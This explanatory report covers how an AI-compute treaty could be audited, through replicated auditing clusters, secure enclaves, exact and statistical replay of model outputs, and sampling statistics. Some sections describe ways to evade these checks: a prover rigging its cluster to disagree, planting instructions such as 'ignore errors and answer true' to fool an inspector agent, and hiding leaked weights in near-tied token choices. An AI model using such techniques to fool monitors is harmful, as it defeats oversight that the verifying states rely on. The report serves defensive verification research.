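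3. Each cluster hashes the traffic and compares the results with the challenged hashes. It then strips off the packaging, rebuilds the question and the reply, and checks them against the manifest.
4. Each cluster runs the declared model on the customer's question and compares the output with the recorded reply.
5. Each cluster screens the job. It checks that the work was inference, that the model is on the approved list and that the reply doesn't serve a forbidden use.
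6. The clusters compare their verdicts.
7. If the verdicts agree, the result leaves through a cleaned exit like the one on the taps, and each side gets a copy.

If the clusters detect no breach, the verifier receives only the hashes it challenged and never learns that the record concerned a lease. If they detect a breach, the result could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

A check can also break down before it produces a verdict. If the record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the challenge outright. If the record matches its hash but the replay gives a different reply, the two sides have to investigate, because the prover may have run another model or logged the wrong settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the environment and the disagreement triggers an investigation, which may find a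 fault in the audit equipment.

A cheating prover could exploit the difference between these outcomes because it can read a challenged record before loading it. If the record contains propaganda from a secret campaign, the prover is certain to fail if it withholds the record. If it instead makes its own cluster disagree with the others, it faces only an investigation, and investigators might attribute the disagreement to a faulty part. The agreed limit on faults therefore has to include these disagreements. A two-to-one split would suggest where investigators should look first, but the third party's cluster cannot decide the result, because Cankaya requires the clusters to agree before anything is released.

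### Replaying the work on untrusted chips

Replaying a large model in a reasonable time requires fast accelerators, which are too complex for either state to vet. Cankaya's design therefore divides the work within each cluster between two devices. A small, simple device called the instructor holds the records and makes the comparisons, and an ordinary accelerator called the executor does the heavy arithmetic.

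In the lease example, the instructor sends the executor the model, the customer's question and the settings, but not the recorded reply. The executor generates its own reply and returns it to the instructor, which compares the two. If the executor also received the recorded reply, sabotaged firmware could send it back, and a false record would pass. Without the recorded reply, the executor has to run the model to produce a matching one.

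Auditors can speed up a replay by feeding the whole recorded reply through the model at once, instead of generating it token by token. The executor then needs the reply, so the instructor must withhold something else. In Cankaya's example, the instructor withholds numbers that the prover recorded from inside the model.

Withholding the expected answer from the executors may not be enough, because the prover supplies the inputs. A prover that had sabotaged the verifier's executor might hide the answer in a prompt it wrote. But for this to work, it would also have to sabotage the third party's executor, which comes from a different supply chain.

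The instructor does only simple jobs, such as comparing bits, managing memory, reading file headers and checking that both sides have signed a program before it runs. Engineers could build it from FPGAs, possibly with a custom design, and keep its logic small enough to prove correct mathematically. Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, a research design in which a small "sentry" chip repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back any output it can't confirm. Its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype of the sentry from only 3,543 lines of hardware code. However, TrustGuard assumes everyone trusts the one sentry, whereas each party in a treaty audit would have its own instructor.

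Comparing the outputs of several computers before acting on them is standard practice in aviation, railways and spaceflight. Those systems mainly guard against random faults, which seldom affect two machines in the same way at once. An attacker can search for a weakness that the machines share, so the long safety record of aircraft computers doesn't show that three clusters would resist a hostile state.

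### Shared clusters and secure enclaves

Shavit's 2023 scheme was simpler because it relied on one cluster that both sides trusted to repeat parts of a training run. With such a cluster, the auditors would not need to compare verdicts. Scher and Thiergart explain that it would be hard to obtain because the states might have to construct a new building in a neutral country, and they would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had introduced a weakness. Open-source processors offer some precedent but are far slower than the best AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think the work might take years of collaboration, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough.

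In 2026, Alejandro Tlaie Boria of the Brussels think tank Pour Demain proposed a facility that uses the trusted execution environments, or secure enclaves, in commercial chips. The developer loads its model into the enclave, the auditor loads its tests, and a controlled exit releases only permitted results. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a trial of the approach on a platform made by their company, Tinfoil. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips and used software to read the model's internal values.

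The enclave slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use and by 33% with the reading software attached. Most of this extra delay came from the encrypted link between the main processor and the accelerator. Normally, one instruction triggers a stored sequence of hundreds of operations for each token. The reading software requires those operations to run one at a time, so far more instructions cross the encrypted link. The 33% slowdown would hardly matter in an audit that replays only a small sample of jobs.

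A treaty might need both Tlaie Boria's facility and Cankaya's environment. The facility is for testing what a model can do and how it works inside, which would help two states decide whether to put the model on the approved list. The environment is for checking what a data centre did with the model afterwards. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar architecture and judges that the enclave technology is ready for production, but that the layer of measuring instruments still needs building and testing.

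*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the most advanced demonstration of an enclave shared by two organisations. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are secret. The evaluation institute AVERI encrypted test prompts from an unpublished part of an MLCommons benchmark and assessed the model's replies. The model processed the prompts in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, so Google could not see the prompts and AVERI could not see the weights. The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

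The method also lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. In practice, some of Google's code didn't meet this condition, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Google also operated the cloud and the service that verified the enclave's signature.

Trask and colleagues state that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. That assumption is reasonable for a commercial evaluation, but in Cankaya's worst case, Chinese inspectors would have to assume that Google, Intel and Nvidia were colluding. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chosen verifier, instead of the manufacturer, might hold the authority to approve software, but that would not remove a flaw hidden in the chip.

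Legal agreements and code review delayed the pilot more than computing did, and this problem would affect any of these designs. In Cankaya's environment, for example, both states would have to review every new screening program before their instructors allowed it to run.

### What nuclear inspectors were allowed to see

Nuclear arms control has faced the same conflict between proof and secrecy. Gamma rays from a warhead can show whether it is genuine, but measuring them in detail would also reveal secrets about its design. Researchers therefore built information barriers, instruments that measure the warhead but show the inspector only a conclusion.

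One of the first information barriers was CIVET, which Brookhaven National Laboratory developed in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a prototype computer with a single custom-designed circuit board. The team included researchers from Brookhaven and the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics. Both sides were meant to develop the software together and run it on hardware simple enough to inspect. Inspectors received a "go" or "no-go" result and never saw the detector data. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, American teams used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in exercises and demonstrations.

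Sandia National Laboratories later built TRIS, which compares an object's radiation with a template from a reference item. One processor analyses the secret measurement, and another handles the operator's instructions and sends out unclassified messages. A metal plate keeps radio signals from passing between them, and both sit in a welded steel case. The inspector learns whether the object matches the template, but not what the template contains.

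Checking a model against the approved list works in much the same way, since the model's hash either matches or doesn't. But CIVET and TRIS performed a few fixed calculations, whereas the auditing environment has to run large models and accept new screening programs, which gives an attacker far more opportunities. There is also no template for fraud or propaganda, so the clusters need some way to judge what a reply was for.

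### Judging what a reply was for

Internet companies have used software to moderate content for decades, but a determined cheat can easily evade keyword filters and simple pattern matching. Cankaya suggests using inspector agents, language models that examine the evidence and return a verdict. An early example is Hausenloy and Li's system, which uses Anthropic's Claude to classify jobs from power and temperature readings. It returns a confidence level and the signals behind each verdict.

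Anthropic's own system, Clio, analyses the content of conversations to show how customers use Claude, and gives staff only high-level summaries. It has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately doesn't connect it to automatic enforcement. That caution seems relevant here because an accusation between governments would have more serious consequences than a suspended account. Cankaya gives no error rates for either system.

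*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) measured how an inspector agent performed. The owner of private files lets the agent, a language model, search and read them, and an outsider sends the agent questions. A filter blocks every answer except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits.

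Rowstron tested this on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. A second language model, acting for the outsider, broke five broad questions into simple ones and drew its conclusions from the answers. Answering the five questions took 20 to 85 minutes per paper.

Two of the questions had fairly objective answers. They asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the published results. Given the right paper, the system answered "yes" in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron read the other five answers and thought they were correct. When he substituted a random paper from the set, the system correctly answered "no" in all 42 cases. That is encouraging, although a completely unrelated paper is much easier to spot than a careful forgery. In a harder test, the system detected that an early version of Rowstron's own code lacked a security feature described in his draft.

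The other three questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. None depended on the paper, so the answers should have been the same in both runs, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron gives the figure as less than 20%, which is true only as a share of all 105 answers. On cryptography, five projects switched between "yes" and "no".

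Rowstron also gave a coding tool full access to the files. It disputed 11 of the original answers, all on these three questions. For one project, the inspector had called the code complete, but the tool found that the source files were empty shells. Both systems used Google's Gemini models, so they may also have made some of the same mistakes, which comparing their answers would not reveal.

Judging whether a reply helps with fraud is probably closer to the three subjective questions than to the two objective ones. This is a problem for an environment that releases results only when three clusters agree. If each cluster ran its own inspector, and each inspector independently gave the less common of two answers 10% of the time on borderline records, all three would agree on only 73% of those records (0.9³ + 0.1³). The rest would trigger investigations even though nobody had cheated. If the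 clusters can reproduce an inspector's calculations exactly, they could all run the same inspector with the same random numbers. They would then agree, but a trick that fooled one would fool all three.

False alarms would be a problem even with perfect agreement. Suppose auditors check 3,000 records a day and one record in 10,000 is forbidden. Suppose also that the inspector catches 90% of forbidden records and flags one innocent record in 1,000. It would flag a forbidden record about once every four days and an innocent one about three times a day, which is about 11 false alarms for every breach it catches.

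### Fooling the inspector

A prover can try to manipulate an inspector agent by planting instructions in the material the agent reads. For example, a comment in a program might tell the agent to ignore errors and answer "true". Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text out without making the audit less accurate, and relies instead on recording the attempt.

Before Rowstron's audit starts, the owner commits to a hash of every file, so the owner can't change the files to suit the questions. Both sides then sign a running record of everything the inspector reads. The outsider can ask whether the files contain planted instructions, and may be able to use the record in court. Rowstron accepts that instructions that fool the inspector might still produce a clean verdict. He emulated the enclave and sent the private files to a commercial model outside it, so the experiment tested the inspector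 more than the enclave's security.

This remedy is weaker between rival states because no court can compel a great power to open its files, and Rowstron's protocol encrypts the full record so that only the owner can read it. Cankaya's system offers a different safeguard by storing records that later inspectors can check again. A planted instruction that fools the inspector in 2026 would have to fool every later inspector too.

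That protection matters because the prover can privately run forbidden jobs through its own copy of each screening program until it finds wording that passes. It will have a copy because both sides must approve each program and the prover's own cluster has to reproduce the verdict. Outsiders can also interfere, because anyone who uses the chatbot can write text that reaches the inspector. A third country might send prompts designed to set off false alarms and wreck the agreement.

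### One environment per data centre, or a few shared sites?

Researchers have changed their minds about where the checking should happen. Harack and colleagues proposed using a separate facility in 2025, and in April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues still planned to send challenged data to one. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* called transferring confidential information into such facilities a key challenge. Cankaya's system overview of June 2026 avoids the transfer by placing an auditing environment in every monitored data centre, but it keeps shared sites as an option.

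More environments mean more places where something can leak. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of a serious leak in a year. With an environment in each of 100 data centres, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.5%. With five shared sites it is about 0.5%, but each site would handle data from 20 data centres, so a leak could expose 20 times as much. The expected loss is the same. Shared sites are therefore safer only if guards can protect five places so much better than a hundred that the benefit outweighs the added risk of moving the data.

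The data would include model weights, because a cluster can't replay a job without the model. A shared site would hold copies of competing companies' most valuable models, making it an obvious target for spies. On-site checking avoids gathering those models in one place.

A three-rack auditing environment would be a much larger addition to a small data centre than to a large one. At 72 accelerators to a rack, a site with 200,000 accelerators has about 2,800 racks, so three more would add about 0.1%. A site with 1,000 accelerators has only 14 racks, so three more would add over a fifth. If the racks cost about the same, that alone would be double the 10% limit that Cankaya sets for the whole audit system. Small sites might therefore have to share an environment or use a smaller one, while the largest sites keep their own.

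## Can an AI computation be repeated exactly enough to check it?

Rounding can make the same model give two different replies to the same question, even when nobody has cheated. Unless auditors can reproduce the rounding too, they must either tolerate such differences, which leaves the prover room to hide data, or risk accusing honest provers.

### Why the same sum can give two answers

AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and drop the rest. As a result, the order of an addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three numbers:

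(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

Writing 0.1 + 10^20 exactly takes 22 digits, but a common number format keeps only about 16. Computing (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 therefore gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding before the subtraction. Computing 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first. AI chips often store numbers with only two or three significant digits, so they round constantly.

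Such sums determine every word a model writes. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software typically adds a random offset to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A number called a seed fixes all the offsets, so a replay with the same seed uses the same ones. But suppose "large" originally has a total of 7.312 and "big" has 7.311. If the replay adds numbers in a different order and this lowers the total for "large" by 0.002, the model writes "big" instead, and everything it writes afterwards may differ too.

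*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times on a model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different replies, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token, without random offsets. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the differences to varying load on the server. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with the load, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The variation looks random to the customer, but anyone who knows the batch size may be able to repeat the calculation exactly.

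### What an exact replay needs

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether an operator could log everything that affects the rounding. He used Nvidia chips and two common inference programs without special settings. With few exceptions, repeated runs matched to the last bit if he kept five things the same:

1. the type of chip;
2. the exact weights, in the number format used;
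3. the parallel layout, meaning how the operator divides the model among chips, both for reading prompts and for writing replies;
4. the software versions, including any custom routines;
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per forward pass. If the chips process some prompts and generate replies to others in the same pass, the log must also include the mix of the two and their lengths. To reproduce the choice of tokens, the auditor also needs the random seed and sampling settings. The content of the other requests in a batch made no difference in Cankaya's tests, so auditors could often replay one customer's conversation without seeing anyone else's.

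The exceptions came from routines that let parallel processors add to the same total in whatever order they finish, which is unpredictable. Cankaya found such routines only in some software for models with heavily compressed weights, and switching to another routine solved the problem. But in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the same model and input produced different tokens in 4 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics processor, and the cause is still unknown. A treaty might therefore have to ban unpredictable routines, and auditors would have to test each new software release for them.

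Auditors may not have the prover's type of chip. Cankaya found that H100 and H200 chips gave identical results, but A100 and H100 chips did not. He therefore wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces each rounding step of the original chip. For instance, an A100 adds eight products at a time to a running total and cuts off digits beyond a fixed width. For some special functions, he tried every possible input on the real chip and stored the results. The results for one function took up 4 gigabytes.

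He tested the emulator on a model with 4 billion weights. In one attention block, a part of the model that relates tokens to one another, all 71 million numbers he compared matched the chip's. The emulator also reproduced a full pass through the model's 36 layers on an A100. It failed on some very short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary routine whose order of addition he hadn't worked out.

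Emulation is slow, but auditors would use it only on samples. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for 3,200 requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. He expects emulation to need at least ten times that much computing power.

An exact replay catches any change that alters even a single recorded digit. It needs no tolerance, so its false-positive rate should be zero in principle. But an incomplete log or an unnoticed routine whose output varies between runs would make genuine records fail, and Cankaya's experiments don't show how often that would happen in a working data centre.

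### Finding a hidden request in a batch

Exact replay can also reveal some undeclared work. If a prover secretly adds a sixteenth request to a batch of 15 customers' requests but logs a batch size of 15, the replay may produce slightly different numbers from the original run. The output tokens will often still match, so detecting the difference requires the prover to have also committed to a hash of some numbers from inside the model.

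This test does not always reveal the batch size. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Replaying on another type of chip without emulation also failed to reveal the batch size, because the differences between the chips were as large as those between batch sizes.

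Some developers are removing the effect of batch size on results. Thinking Machines wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which reduces the server's output by about 20%, according to Cankaya. He reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built similar routines for its V4 models and claims they lose little speed. These routines make replay easier, but auditors could then no longer detect the sixteenth request from the other fifteen results. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require routines whose results depend on batch size, so that auditors can check it.

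Whole-number arithmetic can also make results repeatable, because adding whole numbers in any order gives the same total. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results from a language model on two families of processor, ARM and x86-64. However, it compares the system's speed only with a slower version of itself, not with optimised floating-point software. Operators would also have to convert their models, whereas Cankaya's approach mainly requires them to keep better logs.

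### Replay that tolerates small differences

DiFR is a statistical check for cases where exact replay isn't possible. The prover shares the seed, and the auditor feeds the whole recorded reply through the model at once to find which token the seed should have produced at each position. If the record contains a different token, the auditor measures the gap between the two tokens' totals. A gap of 0.001, as between "large" and "big", looks like rounding error, but a gap of 3 does not. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

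Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each setup. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. They set the threshold so that 1% of honest batches would fail, and measured how many tokens it took to detect various changes:

- **Weights compressed to 4 bits each:** about 300 tokens.
- **The model's working memory stored at lower precision:** typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.
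- **A slight increase in the randomness setting:** hard to detect on the 30-billion-weight model if the auditor's chips differed from the prover's, but detectable within a few thousand tokens if they matched.

A more sensitive version compares compressed copies of the numbers computed inside the model, and it detected the 4-bit weights from two tokens. But it checks only that the numbers fit the text, so a prover could write propaganda by hand, run it through an approved model and record consistent numbers. The token version would catch this, because the model would almost certainly have produced different words with that seed.

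Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used the same kind of score to limit how much a reply could conceal. They counted the tokens that an auditor would accept at each position. A choice among two acceptable tokens can carry one bit of hidden information, and a choice among eight can carry three, but a single acceptable token carries none. On the 30-billion-weight model, this gave the limit of just under 0.5% that Cankaya and colleagues based their leak estimate on, so stealing the weights this way would take more than 200 times as long.

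Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The method judges individual tokens, so an honest reply of 500 tokens would contain up to five false alarms on average at the higher rate, while about one such reply in 20 would contain a false alarm at the lower rate. At either rate, a single flagged token would not be enough evidence to accuse a state.

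*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) confirmed the problem on four models, where between 0.4% and 1.75% of honest tokens failed to match. Raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous flagged at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 replies.

One proposed test pools evidence from many replies. It checks each reply for a mismatch too large to come from a near-tie, and raises an alarm only when such replies become more frequent than in honest traffic. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to set up the test, so a software update could require setting it up again.

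The pooled test caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knows the seed can limit changes to tokens that were nearly tied, where mismatches are common even in honest runs. On the 30-billion-weight model, such an attacker hid about 0.03 bits per token through 250 replies without raising an alarm. That is about a third of the leak Cankaya and colleagues estimated for model outputs. This harder case is more relevant to a treaty audit, because the prover runs the software and would normally know the seed.

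### Replaying pieces of a training run

Training is harder to repeat than inference because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a rounding difference in one step carries into later ones. In inference, a rounding difference in one reply doesn't affect the next customer's reply. Repeating a whole training run would also take as much computation as the original.

Shavit's 2023 scheme reduced the computing needed for a check by repeating only randomly chosen segments of the training run. Each segment lies between two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. The prover commits to a hash of each checkpoint. If a run has 1,000 equally spaced checkpoints, an inspector might pick ten intervals at random, load the checkpoint at the start of each, repeat the declared training and check that the result is close to the next checkpoint.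 This takes about 1% of the computing used for the original run. Because rounding can make the results differ slightly, the inspector has to accept a close match, and a dishonest prover can try to exploit that tolerance.

Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for such methods and added two safeguards. The prover commits to its random seed before training, so it can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. Inspectors also test whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the text it should just have trained on, because training temporarily improves a model's predictions on recent examples. They reported that their methods caught all the attacks known from earlier work. But the checkpoint test is better at confirming that the declared data was used than at ruling out other data, so detecting a small secret addition would still depend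 on replay.

Later research has tried to make the replay exact. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round their results and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication is most of the arithmetic, but repeating a full training step also requires the chips to combine their results in the same order each time.

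*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes verifying training with cryptographic proofs and reports the cost of making training repeatable. For a model with 7 billion weights trained on eight H100s, fixing the order of every calculation added 1.6% to 8.2% to the cost. The same percentages would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to a $100 million training run. But eight H100s normally fit in one server, so this result is weak evidence about runs that use thousands.

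In that test, each chip stored a share of the weights and fetched the rest when it needed them. Large training runs often use tensor parallelism as well, which divides individual multiplications among several chips and adds up their partial results in every layer. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Nvidia's fast method for this addition stops being repeatable when the chips combine more than 128 megabytes at once. The repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%. The proposed solution is a custom routine that always adds in the same order, but it is only a design so far.

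Exact repeatability would also save storage. One copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy for each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. To check an older step, the prover could start from an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training up to that step. This works only if every step in between repeats exactly and the checkpoint includes the training software's internal state as well as the weights.

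### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Most frontier models today are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which changes the result much more than the rounding difference alone would. In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' tests, the two mixture-of-experts models had honest mismatch rates of 1.65% and 1.75%, compared with 0.40% and 0.55% for the other two models. Four models are too few to show that the design caused the difference.

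Exact replay looks more promising for these models than those rates suggest. Cankaya ran three of them repeatedly on contexts of about 120,000 tokens, with tensor parallelism, and the results matched bit for bit. His emulator doesn't yet support such models, but he inspected the code of one and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacked. But some mixture-of-experts systems limit how many tokens each sub-network can take, so other customers' requests can affect where a token goes. Auditors would then have to replay whole batches. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave mixture-of-experts models to later work.

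Reinforcement learning combines both problems. The auditor has to reproduce the model's attempts at a task, the scores they received and the resulting change in the weights. If an attempt involved a web search or a program whose running time varies, the auditor can't recreate the result by replaying the attempt, so the prover must record the result as an input. Many systems also update the weights while attempts are still in progress, so the prover must also log which version of the weights produced each token.

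Developers have reasons to make reinforcement learning repeatable even without audits, because training can become unstable if the software that generates the attempts rounds differently from the software that trains on them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on Thinking Machines' routines to make this training repeatable with SGLang, an inference program. This helps an auditor repeat the attempts and the update, but the auditor would still need the records of outside tools. None of the replay experiments described here covers a frontier-scale reinforcement learning run, although much of the recent progress in AI has come from this kind of training.

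### Which rules need an exact replay?

Approximate replay is probably enough to check declared work against a cap on training computation, because rounding can't make a run of 10^26 operations look like one of 10^25. The bigger risks are a forged transcript and training that the prover never declared.

An approximate check can also fairly easily catch a prover who breaks an approved-models rule by substituting a very different or heavily compressed model. A lightly retrained copy is harder to catch because it might choose the same token almost everywhere. DiFR's main experiments tested changes in precision, settings and sampling, so they don't show how much secret retraining would go undetected. Exact replay would expose even a small change to the weights if the prover had committed to the model's internal numbers.

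To enforce a ban on certain uses, auditors can read the recorded text even if the replay is inexact, because the hash already fixes every word. A tolerance of one mismatched token in a hundred is too small to disguise propaganda as a lease summary, but it could let the prover hide the results of a forbidden job inside thousands of innocent replies.

A rule that allows only inference requires the most precise replay. Approximate replay can show that a declared job was inference, but it can't rule out a hidden request in the batch or training data concealed in the replies. Even exact replay doesn't cover outgoing data that isn't the result of a computation, such as chip temperatures and fan speeds. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the treaty limit how much of that data may leave the site.

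Approximate replay is also a problem in the auditing environment, where three clusters with different hardware must produce the same pass-or-fail result. If a record's score is close to the threshold, small rounding differences could make one cluster pass it and another fail it. Exact emulation would prevent this, provided the emulators on all three clusters reproduced the original chip correctly.

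States could start with approximate checks but require provers to log chip types, software versions, layouts and batch sizes from the first day. Once emulators are ready, auditors could use those logs to replay the old computations exactly, but a batch size that nobody recorded may be impossible to recover.

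## How many records must be checked?

Checking every record could take something like a second data centre, so the auditor has to rely on a sample. The required sample size depends mainly on the smallest violation the two states want to catch.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a share p of the records are false and the auditor picks n records at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of missing the false ones, so all n picks miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

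1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 0.1% of the records are false and checking a false record always exposes it. An auditor who checks 3,000 records then has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3,000).

An auditor who has found nothing wrong needs to know how much cheating the clean result rules out. If a fraction p of all records contain violations, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen records is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same rule, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If none of 300 patients has had it, the true risk could still be as high as 1%.

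Cankaya gives these figures for an AI audit:

| Records checked, all clean | False share ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of catching a false share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.030% | 99.995% |

"95% confidence" means that if the share of false records were above the limit, fewer than one audit in 20 would find no false records. It does not mean that the prover is 95% likely to be honest.

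### Does a bigger data centre need a bigger sample?

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records the site holds. If 0.1% of the records are false, a site with a million records has 1,000 false ones and a site with 17 billion has 17 million. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on a false record at either site, so 3,000 checks are enough for both.

If the states care about a fixed amount of forbidden work, the sample has to grow with the size of the site. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations. If the country had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine 771 a year. If it had 10 million, the same run would use a hundredth as large a share of them, so inspectors would need to examine 77,200 a year.

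Sampling works worst when only one record is false. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the auditor checked three randomly chosen pieces of a 161-piece calculation, so a single false piece had a 1.9% chance of being selected. A stronger proof for each piece would not have raised that chance. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) considers a compressed model with 7 billion weights, stored in about 27 million blocks. If an attacker alters only a few blocks, catching the change with spot checks takes almost as much work as rechecking the whole model.

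### Small shares and repeated audits

Cankaya's main example is a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that handles about 17 billion requests a day. The auditor checks about 11,000 of them, because he estimates that 100 accelerators could produce that many cryptographic proofs daily. If a day's checks find no false records, the auditor can rule out that more than 0.028% of that day's records are false.

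Even 0.028% of 17 billion daily requests is nearly 5 million. If each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second, the average request accounts for about 2,000 tokens, so those 5 million could contain nearly 10 billion tokens of forbidden output a day, enough for a very large propaganda campaign. To rule out as few as 1,000 forbidden requests a day, the auditor would need to check about 51 million requests and find no violations.

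Repeated audits are much more likely to catch steady cheating than a single audit. Suppose the prover makes 0.001% of its requests, or 170,000 a day, for a forbidden purpose. One day's 11,000 checks have a 10% chance of catching at least one of them. After 30 days the auditor has made 330,000 checks, and the chance is 1 − 0.99999^330,000, or about 96%.

If the prover instead makes 170,000 forbidden requests on a single day and then stops, the chance of detection stays at 10%, however long the auditor checks later traffic. But fitting a month's forbidden requests into one day would not help the prover. Those 5.1 million requests would make up 0.03% of the day's traffic, and the day's checks would catch at least one with about 96% probability. Similarly, Shavit found that training on fewer chips for up to 100 times as long reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%.

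A short violation is therefore hard to catch mainly when it is small in total, but it can also do its damage before the verifier examines the records. The stored hashes let the verifier return to a day and draw another 330,000 records from it, though it would need some reason to suspect that day. The verifier should spread its routine checks evenly across the month. If it took the whole month's sample from one random day, it would miss a one-day violation 29 times out of 30.

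### Checks that miss violations

If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the auditor replaces p with p/2 in the formula. Ruling out a false share of 0.1% then takes 6,000 clean checks instead of 3,000.

Even very weak checks can catch widespread cheating if the auditor runs enough of them. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to catch companies that secretly serve customers a cheaper model. With the alarm threshold set to make false alarms very rare, a single check caught a swapped model 42% to 99% of the time, but caught a model run at lower numerical precision only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. If a company cheats on a tenth of its requests, the auditor needs about 29 checks to be 95% sure of catching it at the 99% detection rate, and about 2,300 at the 1.3% rate.

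This calculation assumes that every violation is equally likely to be caught. But a screening program that catches half of all test cases may catch some kinds of violation every time and others never. A prover that has practised on its own copy of the program would use the kinds the program never catches, and running it on more records would not expose them.

Guo and colleagues' auditor also poses as an ordinary customer and asks the company to prove that it answered correctly. This would help little in a treaty audit, because the prover could serve all its customers honestly while running forbidden jobs for itself. A treaty auditor therefore has to sample from all the recorded traffic.

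### False alarms

The expected number of false alarms is the number of honest records checked multiplied by the chance that an honest record fails. If that chance is one in 100,000, an auditor who checks 3,000 honest records a day would get a false alarm about once a month. At 11,000 records a day, it would be about once every nine days, and at a million, about ten times a day. A larger sample lets the auditor rule out smaller violations, but it creates more disputes unless the checks also become more accurate.

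One remedy is to tolerate a few failed checks. Guo and colleagues would make 3,000 checks a day and accept up to three flagged requests. At their estimated false-alarm rate, an honest company would exceed that limit on fewer than one day in 10 million. However, tolerating failures slows detection. If a company cheats on 10% of requests, and checking one of those requests has a 1% chance of flagging it, the company would exceed the limit on only about 35% of days, although it would almost certainly do so within a month.

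The false-alarm rate is uncertain. Guo and colleagues tested a few thousand honest requests and had no false alarms. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the rate is below roughly 0.1%. They estimated a much lower rate, under one in 100,000, by extrapolating from the most extreme honest results. If the true rate were 0.1%, an honest company would exceed the limit on about 35% of days.

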